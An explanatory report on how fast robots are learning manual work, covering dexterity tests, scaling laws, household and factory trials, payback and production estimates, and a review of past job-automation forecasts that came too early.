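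In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson explains that a camera on the robot's wrist, close to the fingers, shows how things bend and squash. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife flexing and the bread compressing, and the model learns to adjust the robot's movements in response. Zheng and colleagues' robot also relied on head and wrist cameras. It had hands with 22 movable joints, and its tasks included separating one card from a tightly stacked deck.

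So robots without a sense of touch can do some tasks that experts thought would require it. These results don't refute Brooks's narrower claim about learning from video of people, because both systems also learned from remote-controlled robots. The results also leave out much of what a worker would need. Holson warns that Physical Intelligence's robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. Rivière and Denain note that the company didn't show the robot using a key on other locks, and that the robot was about five times slower than a person.

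A wrist camera also helps little where it can't see, such as inside a pocket or behind the parts in a computer case, or when an object doesn't visibly bend before it breaks. Brooks's match experiment suggests how a robot without touch might perform more generally. The woman did eventually light the match, but she could still feel forces through the rest of her hand, and an employer would care about the fumbling. In mid-2026, Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* still listed his 2018 prediction that dexterous robot hands won't be generally available before 2030.

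### How predictably robots improve with more data

Developers of language models can predict fairly well how much a given increase in data will reduce a model's errors. Generalist reports the same for robots. It trained models on different amounts of broad data, fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks, and found that the error in predicting movements follows a power law:

L = (Dc / D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the amount of broad training data, and Dc and α are constants that Generalist fits for each set of tasks. If α were 0.1, a made-up value, doubling the data would cut the error by about 7%. The trend held only for large enough models. Models with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) stopped improving early.

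Success on real robots also rose with more data, reaching 99% in some cases. But Generalist got its best results using both broad data and more than 550 hours of data on the specific tasks, so broad training hasn't removed the need for task-specific examples. In April 2026, The Robot Report wrote that Generalist's next model still couldn't solve all tasks, and that some would need success rates above 99% to be useful.

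Zheng and colleagues found a similarly regular trend with human video, L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D), where L is the error. They describe D as hours of video, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours, so they presumably mean thousands of hours. Each doubling of the data then lowers the error by about 0.002, so each further improvement of that size takes twice as much video as the last. The formula predicts errors on recordings of people. Robots' scores also rose with more data, but Zheng and colleagues measured them at only five amounts of data.

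*The Curse of Precision* (2026) measures failure rates directly, which matter more to an employer than average error. On three tasks, including putting a peg in a hole, the failure rate fell as a power law as the number of demonstrations grew. Suppose the rate falls with the square root of the amount of data, an exponent chosen only for illustration. Cutting failures from 48%, the average in Physical Intelligence's household tests, to 1% would then take about 2,300 times as much data, or almost 21,000 hours instead of nine. More varied pretraining or practice on the robot's own mistakes could reduce that considerably.

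Precision raises the cost further. The same study relates the number of demonstrations N to the allowed error P:

log N = a + b / (P − c)

The constant c is the limit of the system's precision, and the data needed grows without bound as P approaches it. Suppose c is 1 mm and tightening the tolerance from 5 mm to 3 mm multiplies the data needed by ten. Going from 3 mm to 2 mm then multiplies it by another hundred. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson guessed from videos that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to about 1–3 cm, which is good enough for folding towels but not for most assembly work.

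Training robots with new environments and objects often helps more than adding demonstrations under the same conditions, according to *Teach and Grow* (2026), which reviews earlier scaling studies. Holson's rule of thumb is that each step towards coping with unfamiliar conditions takes about ten times as much data. *Teach and Grow* also points out that the scaling laws in those studies mostly describe training before a robot starts work, so they don't directly predict how quickly it could learn new skills on the job.

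## What can robots do now, and when could they do most manual work?

Robots that choose their own movements already pick goods in commercial warehouses, with a success rate above 99%. In unfamiliar homes, one leading company's robots complete three simple chores a little over half the time. Much of the world's manual work is done in places such as building sites and hotel rooms, which are more like unfamiliar homes than warehouses.

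### Epoch AI's assessment, task by task

For Epoch AI's assessment of February 2026, Rivière and Denain defined a set of tasks and looked for the best robot of any shape at each one. They left out scripted and remote-controlled robots, which excludes most industrial robots in use. They then put each task on one of five levels:

1. Early research: robots have done only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
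3. Validated in lab: robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task for real, in a small area or a limited role.
5. Production deployment: robots do it commercially, to the required quality and safety, and are worth the money.

| Task | Level in February 2026 | Best results at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% reliable, at about human speed |
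| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | 95% accurate (company claim), four times slower than a worker |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and 75% on jeans (company claims), five to ten times slower |
| Connecting cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | 100% with four rigid plugs in the open, at 27 seconds each |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks while a person does the screwing |
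| Cooking simple meals | Early research | A sandwich, 2.5 times slower than a person |

Some of the definitions are demanding. The furniture robot has to build a model it hasn't trained on, and the cook has to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. A restaurant that only wanted meat grilled could already use a robot arm if someone cut up the ingredients.

Warehouse picking works because companies can arrange the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles books and bags of sweets in an area without people, and calls for help with the few items it can't manage. Boston Dynamics' Stretch apparently unloads heavy boxes faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to the right container. In laundry, too, the best commercial results come from uniform items, which vary much less than a family's washing. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for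 ten clients in three months, and 99% were good enough.

Rivière and Denain call the main bottleneck transfer, a robot's ability to cope with objects, places or tasks it hasn't trained on. Robots that only have to move around are further ahead than robots that handle things, because a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Construction work requires both moving and handling, on sites that change daily, and most construction robots do a single step, such as bricklaying or surveying.

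Package-sorting robots have improved since February. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report from June, describes a robot from the Beijing company Xingdong Era that turns parcels label up and drops them into the right slot. The company says it works at over 85% of a person's rate and handles up to 1,200 parcels an hour. If so, it has closed most of a fourfold speed gap, and package sorting is now at least at the pilot level.

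The evidence that robots can handle cables is stronger for production lines than for PC cases. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids (roughly human-shaped robots) plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. There is less reason to move cooking or furniture up a level, because the best-publicised trials of 2026 involved feeding machines, sorting, folding and tidying.

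### Holson's household challenges

Benjie Holson's challenges, discussed earlier as a test of whether robots need touch, also show how fast robots are improving at household tasks. In September 2025 he set fifteen challenges at bronze, silver and gold levels. To win, an entrant had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working by itself. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* allowed the robot ten times as long as Holson had taken.

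He expected robots to do some of the bronze tasks within two months, most of the others in the following six, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. Scientific American reports that Physical Intelligence did 11 of the 15 within about three months. Those 11 seem to include peeling an orange with a metal tool, which broke the rules, so the stricter count is 10. *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (GMT8Press, 2026) reports that in April Xingdong Era's robot peeled an orange by hand and beat Physical Intelligence's time with the key by 25%.

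A robot can win a medal without being able to do the task reliably. In these challenges, Physical Intelligence's robots had the 52% average success rate mentioned earlier, and on average they got 72% of the way through a task. At that success rate, a company that films three attempts has an 89% chance of recording at least one success. Physical Intelligence says it could have raised the rate with more work.

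The robot failed the dress shirt task because its gripper doesn't fit inside a sleeve. Holson, who compares today's robots to "a three year old with the patience of a computer", had guessed that hanging up a dress shirt was three to ten years away. His harder second round of tasks, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, includes separating an egg yolk and putting on a duvet cover. Robots must also clean up ketchup without leaving any residue, because readers had complained that the robots in the first round waved the sponge about without cleaning much.

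### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Holson's rules let a company train its robot on the same lock and table it would use in the video. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, has since run a better test of whether a robot's skills carry over to new places. In September 2026 it published trials of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes around San Francisco that its robots had never entered. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model that hadn't first trained on Figure's dataset of human behaviour. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials. All these numbers come from the company itself.

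The robots had three chores: putting away 13 to 15 toys, folding towels into a basket, and making a bed. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a trial failed if even one toy was left on the floor or if a person intervened for safety. The robots had practised the same chores elsewhere, so only the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new.

The strict marking makes the robots look clumsier than they are. If a robot put away all 14 toys in 56% of attempts, the average success rate, and its chances with each toy were independent, it would put away any given toy about 96% of the time. The same calculation gives 84% per toy for the weaker model, which had a 9% success rate. But a parent would still have to check the floor for missed toys.

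The 9% also comes from a weak baseline. Figure's comparison model started from random weights, while most robot models, including Figure's previous one, Helix 02, start from a vision-language model. Helix 02 is a better comparison. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 used half as much task data and did as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had done at a single site where it had trained. That is progress in transferring skills to new places, though only for three chores.

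Robots are still slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a Figure video in which the robot takes more than five minutes to fold four towels. On a different set of household tasks, robots fail about 88% of the time, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported in Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026). Success rates of 12% and 56% can both be right because they depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose and how much the robot has practised them.

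The company 1X is already taking orders for a humanoid home robot, NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and says US deliveries start in 2026. It describes NEO's autonomy as basic, and owners can book a remote human expert to supervise harder chores. Any estimate of how much housework such robots have automated should account for those experts' hours.

### Factory trials in 2026

Factories are easier for robots than homes, and the companies running trials there compare the robots' speed with that of the people working beside them. Aitu, a Chinese sewing technology company, has robots that lift pieces of fabric and lay them in position for a sewing machine. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports Aitu's claim that the robots separate the pieces correctly 97% of the time, for one type of product and one fabric. Aitu's chief executive said in June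 that the robots worked at 20–30% of a person's efficiency.

Another Chinese robot, the G2, cuts screw threads in aluminium seat-belt parts. It takes as little as 12.9 seconds per part, compared with about 18 seconds when a worker did it. Its maker also says that a G2 at an electronics factory completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. If those tasks were similar and the shift was typical, the robot's true error rate is probably below 0.13%, but the company may have chosen to publicise an unusually good shift.

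Carmakers are also testing humanoids. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot positioned more than 90,000 metal parts for welding over ten months in 2025. It ran for about 1,250 hours, or roughly 50 seconds per part. BMW later tested Figure's robots on moving parts from containers into trolleys. In August 2026, a BMW logistics executive said "they're still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. Mercedes is testing humanoids from Apptronik, and Hyundai plans to have Boston Dynamics' robots organise parts for assembly workers.

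| Robot's work | Speed compared with a person | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placing fabric for sewing | 20–30% | Aitu, June 2026 |
| Turning and sorting parcels | Over 85% | Xingdong Era, June 2026 |
| Cutting threads in seat-belt parts | Up to 140% | Factory trial of the G2, July 2026 |
| Moving car parts into trolleys | Below 100% | BMW, August 2026 |

The fastest robot in the table does the most repetitive job, and it may not need a human shape to do it. Ben Armstrong of MIT told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs. GM is testing robotic arms and hands without legs. Rivière and Denain describe a related view, that more dexterous robots would add little because factories have already split their work between specialized machines and people who mostly think.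 However, a general-purpose robot could suit small workshops that can't afford a custom production line.

Published trials probably make robots look more capable than they are. A reporter for 潮新闻 found that a team of humanoid robots at a Zeekr car factory had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment, and several other manufacturers gave the same reason for refusing visits.

### When a robot pays for itself

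A slow robot can still be worth buying if it works long hours. At a quarter of a person's speed, a robot that runs 20 hours a day does five human-hours of work (20 × ¼). That is more than half of an eight-hour shift. The buyer then has to subtract the time people spend supervising it and clearing up its mistakes:

hours saved per day = speed × running hours − supervision − fixing failures

payback in years = price / (hours saved per day × hourly pay × days per year)

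The table below applies this to an imaginary factory where labour costs $25 an hour and the robots run 300 days a year. It ignores electricity and repairs. The higher robot price is the upper end of a Bank of America estimate, in Fortune (2026), of the cost of producing a Western humanoid at the pilot stage. The lower one is the price of a NEO. One person supervises ten robots, and each task would take a worker one minute. When a robot fails, someone spends ten minutes fixing the problem and doing the task.

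| Case | Human-hours saved a day | Payback at $100,000 | Payback at $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarter speed, no supervision or failures | 5 | 2.7 years | 6 months |
| With supervision | 3 | 4.4 years | 11 months |
| With supervision and 2% failures | 2 | 6.7 years | 16 months |
| With supervision and 5% failures | 0.5 | 27 years | 5.3 years |
| Full speed, with supervision and 2% failures | 14 | 11 months | 2 months |

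At a 6% failure rate, the quarter-speed robot would save no money even if it were free. The 95% accuracy that Figure claimed for sorting packages would barely be enough in this factory, while the 99% or more achieved in warehouse picking would be plenty. Making the robot four times as fast cuts the payback time to a seventh, because it gets much more done under the same supervision. Rivière and Denain's claim that speed isn't the main obstacle to using robots is true where robots need little supervision.

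Twenty hours a day is also optimistic for a robot on legs. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, and wheeled ones for 10 to 20. BMW's 1,250 hours in ten months come to about four hours a day. At a quarter of a person's speed, a robot working four hours a day would do one hour of human work, instead of the five it would do in twenty hours.

Aitu estimates that its robot would pay for itself in about 18 months. At 25% of a worker's speed for 20 hours a day, it would save 2,250 hours of human labour in that time. Assuming labour costs $5 an hour, the robot and its upkeep would have to cost no more than about $11,000. Bank of America estimated the parts for a Chinese humanoid at $35,000 in 2025. Aitu's robot has wheels and simple pincers, so it may be much cheaper, but the estimate looks optimistic unless the robot also speeds up.

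Speed matters less in homes, because the owner can go out while the robot works. Rivière and Denain calculate that a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner at $175 a visit, or in more than four years if it did only half the cleaner's work. They think a large market would open up for a robot that could fold laundry and clean with over 90% reliability, which is well above what Figure's robots achieved in unfamiliar homes.

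### How many robots the world can make

Once a robot is good enough, companies still have to build it in enormous numbers. Bank of America expects worldwide shipments of humanoids to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, nearly doubling every year. If they grow at a steady rate, companies would ship about 2.4 million over those five years. That would be about one robot for every three of the roughly 7 million labourers and movers in the US alone.

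Billions of people do physical work, as Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, point out. Suppose the aim is a billion robots, and each lasts ten years. Factories would have to make 100 million a year to keep up that number, which is roughly how many motor vehicles the world produces. From 90,000 a year, that takes about ten doublings:

- If output doubles every year, it gets there in 2036.
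- If it doubles every two years, it gets there in 2046.
- If it grows by 11% a year, as installations of industrial robots did in 2025, it takes 67 years.

The number of robots needed per worker matters much less. If robots matched human speed and ran 20 hours a day, 400 million could replace a billion people working eight hours a day. That is 1.3 fewer doublings than one robot per worker would require. At a quarter of human speed, the same work would take 1.6 billion robots, or 0.7 more doublings than one per worker.

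If robot production doubled every year until it reached 100 million a year in 2036, the world would have about 200 million robots by then. If production then stayed level, it would still take until around 2044 to reach a billion.

Fast growth is plausible partly because demand would be large. Denain and Rivière argue that a cheap robot able to do most manual tasks would have nearly unlimited buyers. Costs are also falling, and Bank of America expects the parts for a Chinese humanoid to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. China's government wants the capacity to deploy about 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, and the carmaker BYD planned to put more than 20,000 of its own into its factories this year. 中财网's *Figure零样本家务实测成功 人形机器人量产拐点将至* (2026) reports that the Chinese company UBTech has opened a plant with capacity for roughly 10,000 robots that makes one every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000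 robots take about 1,670 hours, or one eight-hour shift a day for most of a working year, so the plant could make far more by running day and night. Robots also needn't be humanoid, and factories already install over 600,000 industrial robots a year and have 5 million in use.

Forecasters have already underestimated production once. In April 2025, the research firm Interact Analysis expected companies to ship only about 40,000 humanoids in 2032, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025). Companies shipped over 13,000 in 2025 alone, according to a count by the research firm Omdia cited in Robots in Life's *Analiza rynku*. Bank of America's figure for 2026 is more than double Interact Analysis's forecast for 2032.

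But making robots is easier than finding work they can do. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) found that production rose tenfold in 2025 while real-world use rose by just 10%. If most of those robots went to laboratories, training centres and displays, demand from those places could run out long before output reaches the millions. Brooks argues that supply chains, installation and customer support each take a huge effort to expand, though people assume they will grow by themselves once a product works.

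Customers also need time to get used to robots. Robert Playter of Boston Dynamics says in McKinsey's *From demos to deployment* that companies often spend two to three years with their first robots before they want more. If a firm waited that long before each expansion, going from ten robots to a hundred and then to a thousand would take four to six years, even with unlimited supply.

### Dated forecasts

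Holson used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away. After seeing robots complete his challenges, he told Scientific American early in 2026 that he now thinks "at least six", which means about 2032 at the earliest. He had expected even a useful demonstration in a home to take much longer. The remaining problems are mostly reliability and safety. For example, a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone.

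People who run factory trials also expect gradual change, even though their companies sell robots and have little reason to be pessimistic. Boston Dynamics expects more advanced pilots with Hyundai in 2027 and factory use around 2028. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 proving that robots can do single steps, then start using them at scale for several connected tasks between 2028 and 2030. Aitu's chief executive thinks robots will need at least another ten years to fully replace people in clothing factories.

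Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus lean towards fast progress. On the question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot…*, 112 people gave a 74% chance that someone will sell such a robot, able to learn new tasks from video, for under $20,000, up from 45% at an earlier reading. A single product would be enough for a yes, even if it was unreliable at housework.

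A smaller group of 23 forecasters, in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), estimated that companies will sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031, more than the 2.4 million humanoids of every kind on Bank of America's projected path. The bank's lower total seems easier to believe, given how little housework robots can do today. One professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* also sees production as a constraint, because eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots.

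The LEAP panel answered questions about robotics in a recent round. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the panel's experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater overall impact than they had the previous summer. They could have raised that forecast because they expected more from AI in office work, without expecting any more from robots.

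None of these forecasts gives a date for most manual work. For robots to do it before 2040, robot production would have to double every year without levelling off, and robots would have to become dependable in unfamiliar places by the early 2030s, or nobody would buy that many. The 2040s or later look more likely. That estimate could easily be too late, though, since Holson expected his challenges to last more than a year and robots completed most of them in three months.

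## Why have many predictions of job automation come too early?

Holson was too cautious about household robots, but most of the best-known predictions about machines taking over people's work have been too early. The table lists six of them.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | 41 years late so far |
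| Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, 2013 | Occupations with 47% of US jobs are potentially automatable | "Perhaps a decade or two", so 2023 to 2033 | Most of these jobs still need people; the later date is open |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021, or possibly 2026 | AI is better on some tests of reading scans; the US has more radiologists than in 2016 |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | Over a million self-driving Tesla taxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |
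| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2026 to May 2030 | The later date is open |
| Mustafa Suleyman, 2026 | AI fully automates most tasks of lawyers, accountants and similar workers | February to August 2027 | Open |

This list can help explain why automation forecasts come too early. It can't show how often they do, since people remember such predictions partly because they failed or sounded extreme.

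### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon helped found AI research and later won a Nobel prize in economics. His sentence about machines doing "any work a man can do" comes from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*. He was predicting what machines would be able to do, not how widely they would be used, so slow adoption doesn't explain why he was wrong. By 1985, his deadline, no machine came close, and AI research was in one of its "winters", a period when progress stalled and funding dried up. Even in 2026, the best robots fail in a large share of attempts to make a bed or tidy up toys.

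Simon had been optimistic for years. In a 1957 talk quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), he said that machines already existed "that think, that learn, and that create". Early researchers may have been so confident partly because they expected to find out fairly quickly how the human mind works. They could then have written its methods into a program, but people can't state most of those methods, a problem known as Polanyi's paradox.

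### What the 47% measured

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, produced what is probably the most quoted number in this field. They arrived at it in four steps:

1. With a group of machine learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each one automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable only if they thought the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all its tasks, given enough data.
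2. They took nine ratings for each occupation from O*NET. The ratings cover abilities they considered hard for machines, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation.
3. A statistical model learned how the 70 labels depended on the nine ratings, then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
4. They added up the workers in every occupation with a probability above 70%. These made up 47% of US employment. Another 19% worked in medium-risk occupations and 33% in low-risk ones.

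The model combines the nine ratings into a score f and turns it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a 50% probability of automation, and a score of about 0.85 gives the 70% needed to count as high risk. The total includes every worker in an occupation at 71% and none in an occupation at 69%, so the 47% isn't the predicted share of jobs that machines would take.

Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation they had labelled automatable and one they hadn't, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. This shows that their opinions followed a consistent pattern, but not that the opinions were right, which they say nobody can judge until an occupation has been computerised.

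Frey and Osborne also wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." Their method leaves out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, so it concerns only the earliest of the three dates for a task, when a machine can do it. But readers had some reason to take the 47% as a forecast of job losses, because Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. They expected a first wave in which computers would replace most workers in transport and logistics and the bulk of office support staff.

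The best-known correction came three years later, when Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) pointed out in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used a survey that asked individual workers about their tasks, and estimated that 9% of US jobs were automatable. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, with national estimates from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria.

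If Frey and Osborne's model rates bookkeeping as high-risk, then all of a group of 100 bookkeepers count as at risk. If the survey shows that 80 of them regularly deal with customers or suppliers face to face, a task-based method might count only the other 20. This difference in method explains most of the gap between 47% and 9%. But the lower figure can mislead too, because a job like the builder's bookkeeper's counts as safe even after software takes over most of its hours. Hyee summarises later OECD research that used a similar approach and got 14% on average and 10% for the US.

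The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* tracked employment in 21 countries over about a decade. Employment grew by 6% in the jobs that OECD researchers had rated high-risk and by 18% in those rated low-risk. The ratings partly predicted which jobs would grow more slowly, but even the high-risk group grew. The paper tested the OECD's own ratings, not the 2013 estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk.

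Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations by risk of automation has been only partly accurate. They were right that robots would struggle with cluttered homes and irregular objects. But they also thought highly creative work would be safe for decades, and they rated most jobs in science, engineering and the arts as low-risk and many service and construction jobs as high-risk. Since then, AI has become good at writing software and making illustrations, while robots still do little of the work on building sites.

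### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel prize, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten years, which have now passed.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would take over diagnosing from images, separates that prediction from Hinton's advice to stop training people for that work. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on many things outside it.

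The prediction was fairly accurate. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. According to Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, by early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology.

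The prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete has been wrong so far. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings for them, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by another 5% between 2024 and 2034. An ageing population explains part of this demand.

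According to an extract in New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025), Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Even for image analysis, good test results haven't carried over reliably to hospitals. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains that most models answer one question about one kind of scan, such as whether a chest CT shows lung nodules. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work. A model's performance can also drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, which may use different equipment. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

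Breast screening shows how far a tool's results in practice can fall short of its early trials. In the 1990s, trials found that radiologists spotted more cancers with the help of early detection software. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, began paying extra for it in 2001, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven clinics that had adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In another trial, doctors who used the software caught barely half of the malignancies, while doctors who read the same films without it caught 68%. Many seem to have assumed that a film was clean if the software didn't flag it. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

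False alarms are a separate problem, because most diseases are rare among the people scanned. Suppose ten of 1,000 scans show a disease, and a tool catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the healthy scans. It will flag nine or ten scans correctly and about 50 wrongly, and a radiologist has to check them all. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiology down for this reason.

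Langlotz also explains why a tool that outperforms a radiologist doesn't make the radiologist redundant. In his example, AI finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would miss 0.5%, a tenth of what the AI misses alone. In practice, some nodules are hard for both to find, so the gain is smaller, but a hospital would still have a reason to keep the radiologist.

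Law and insurance make it hard for hospitals to let AI read scans alone. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA has much stricter requirements for a tool that works without a doctor, including proof that it will reject blurry or unusual images. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. One tool that works alone checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Its maker promises to cover clinics for the tool's mistakes if they follow strict rules about which patients and images they use it on.

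Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study in three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. If AI did all the reading and nobody had to check it, a radiologist could handle at most about 1.6 times as many patients (1/(1 − 0.36)). A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the study counts meals as working time and includes radiologists who mainly perform procedures, so the share is probably higher for radiologists who mainly read scans.

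AI use in radiology is widespread but not universal. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had started trying or using AI reported a high degree of success.

Hinton's advice may have done some harm. A young doctor who wrote an essay for The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions, and the US now has a shortage of radiologists.

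### Driverless cars

An early forecast about driverless cars was too pessimistic. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane cited a left turn across oncoming traffic as a task that would be very hard to reduce to rules. Six years later, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

Forecasters then erred in the other direction, predicting self-driving vehicles too early. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that there would be a million robotaxis the following year. Frey and Osborne expected truck driving to be automated "soon". The company Aurora began driverless freight runs on a Texas motorway only in 2025, and nearly all American trucks still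 have drivers.

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and later turned it into a separate company, Waymo. In December 2018, Waymo began charging for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, usually with an employee behind the wheel. It opened rides without a driver to the public there in October 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. By early 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. If we assume a full-time taxi driver gives 80 rides a week, that is the work of about 5,000 drivers.

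Much of the delay came from the difficulty of making mostly reliable systems reliable enough to use. A driverless car that handles 99% of junctions correctly can look impressive in a video, but it would be lethal in daily use. Human drivers also set a high standard, because Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death on the road. To be 95% confident that its cars were at least as safe, a developer would need them to drive 240 million miles without a death, which would take 24 years for a test fleet driving ten million miles a year. Developers can learn sooner from minor crashes, which are much more common, but they still have to find and fix failures in situations that may come up only once in many thousands of miles.

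Brin's forecast was three to seven years late, depending on whether rides in Phoenix alone count as fulfilling it. That isn't a terrible miss for a new technology. But offering rides in Phoenix is a much smaller change than ending driving as a job, and many people who heard such promises expected both at about the same time.

### What AI executives have predicted

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, traces what Amodei has said since:

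- In January 2026 he wrote that AI acts as a "general labor substitute for humans" and could create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay.
- In May he was more hopeful. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people can spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive.
- In June he warned again, saying that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

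The May and June statements are compatible, because higher productivity protects jobs only if demand keeps up, and Amodei may doubt that it will. Given the June warning, it would be wrong to say he has dropped his prediction.

In February 2026, Suleyman gave a deadline of 12 to 18 months for tasks to be "fully automated". *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in June he said he expected AI to help white-collar workers complete tasks, not replace their roles. This is partly a clarification, since his original prediction was already about tasks, but helping workers with tasks is hard to reconcile with fully automating them.

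Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, went furthest in admitting a mistake. In May 2026 he said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off".

Only the early end of Amodei's range has passed. For the rest of his forecast to come true, US unemployment would have to rise from 4.2% in June 2026 to at least 10% by May 2030, putting roughly ten million more people out of work. In September 2026, Anthropic outlined three levels of disruption to the US job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) covers these scenarios, and its headline gives a period of four years for the possible loss. Presenting separate scenarios at least shows readers that the company isn't committed to one outcome.

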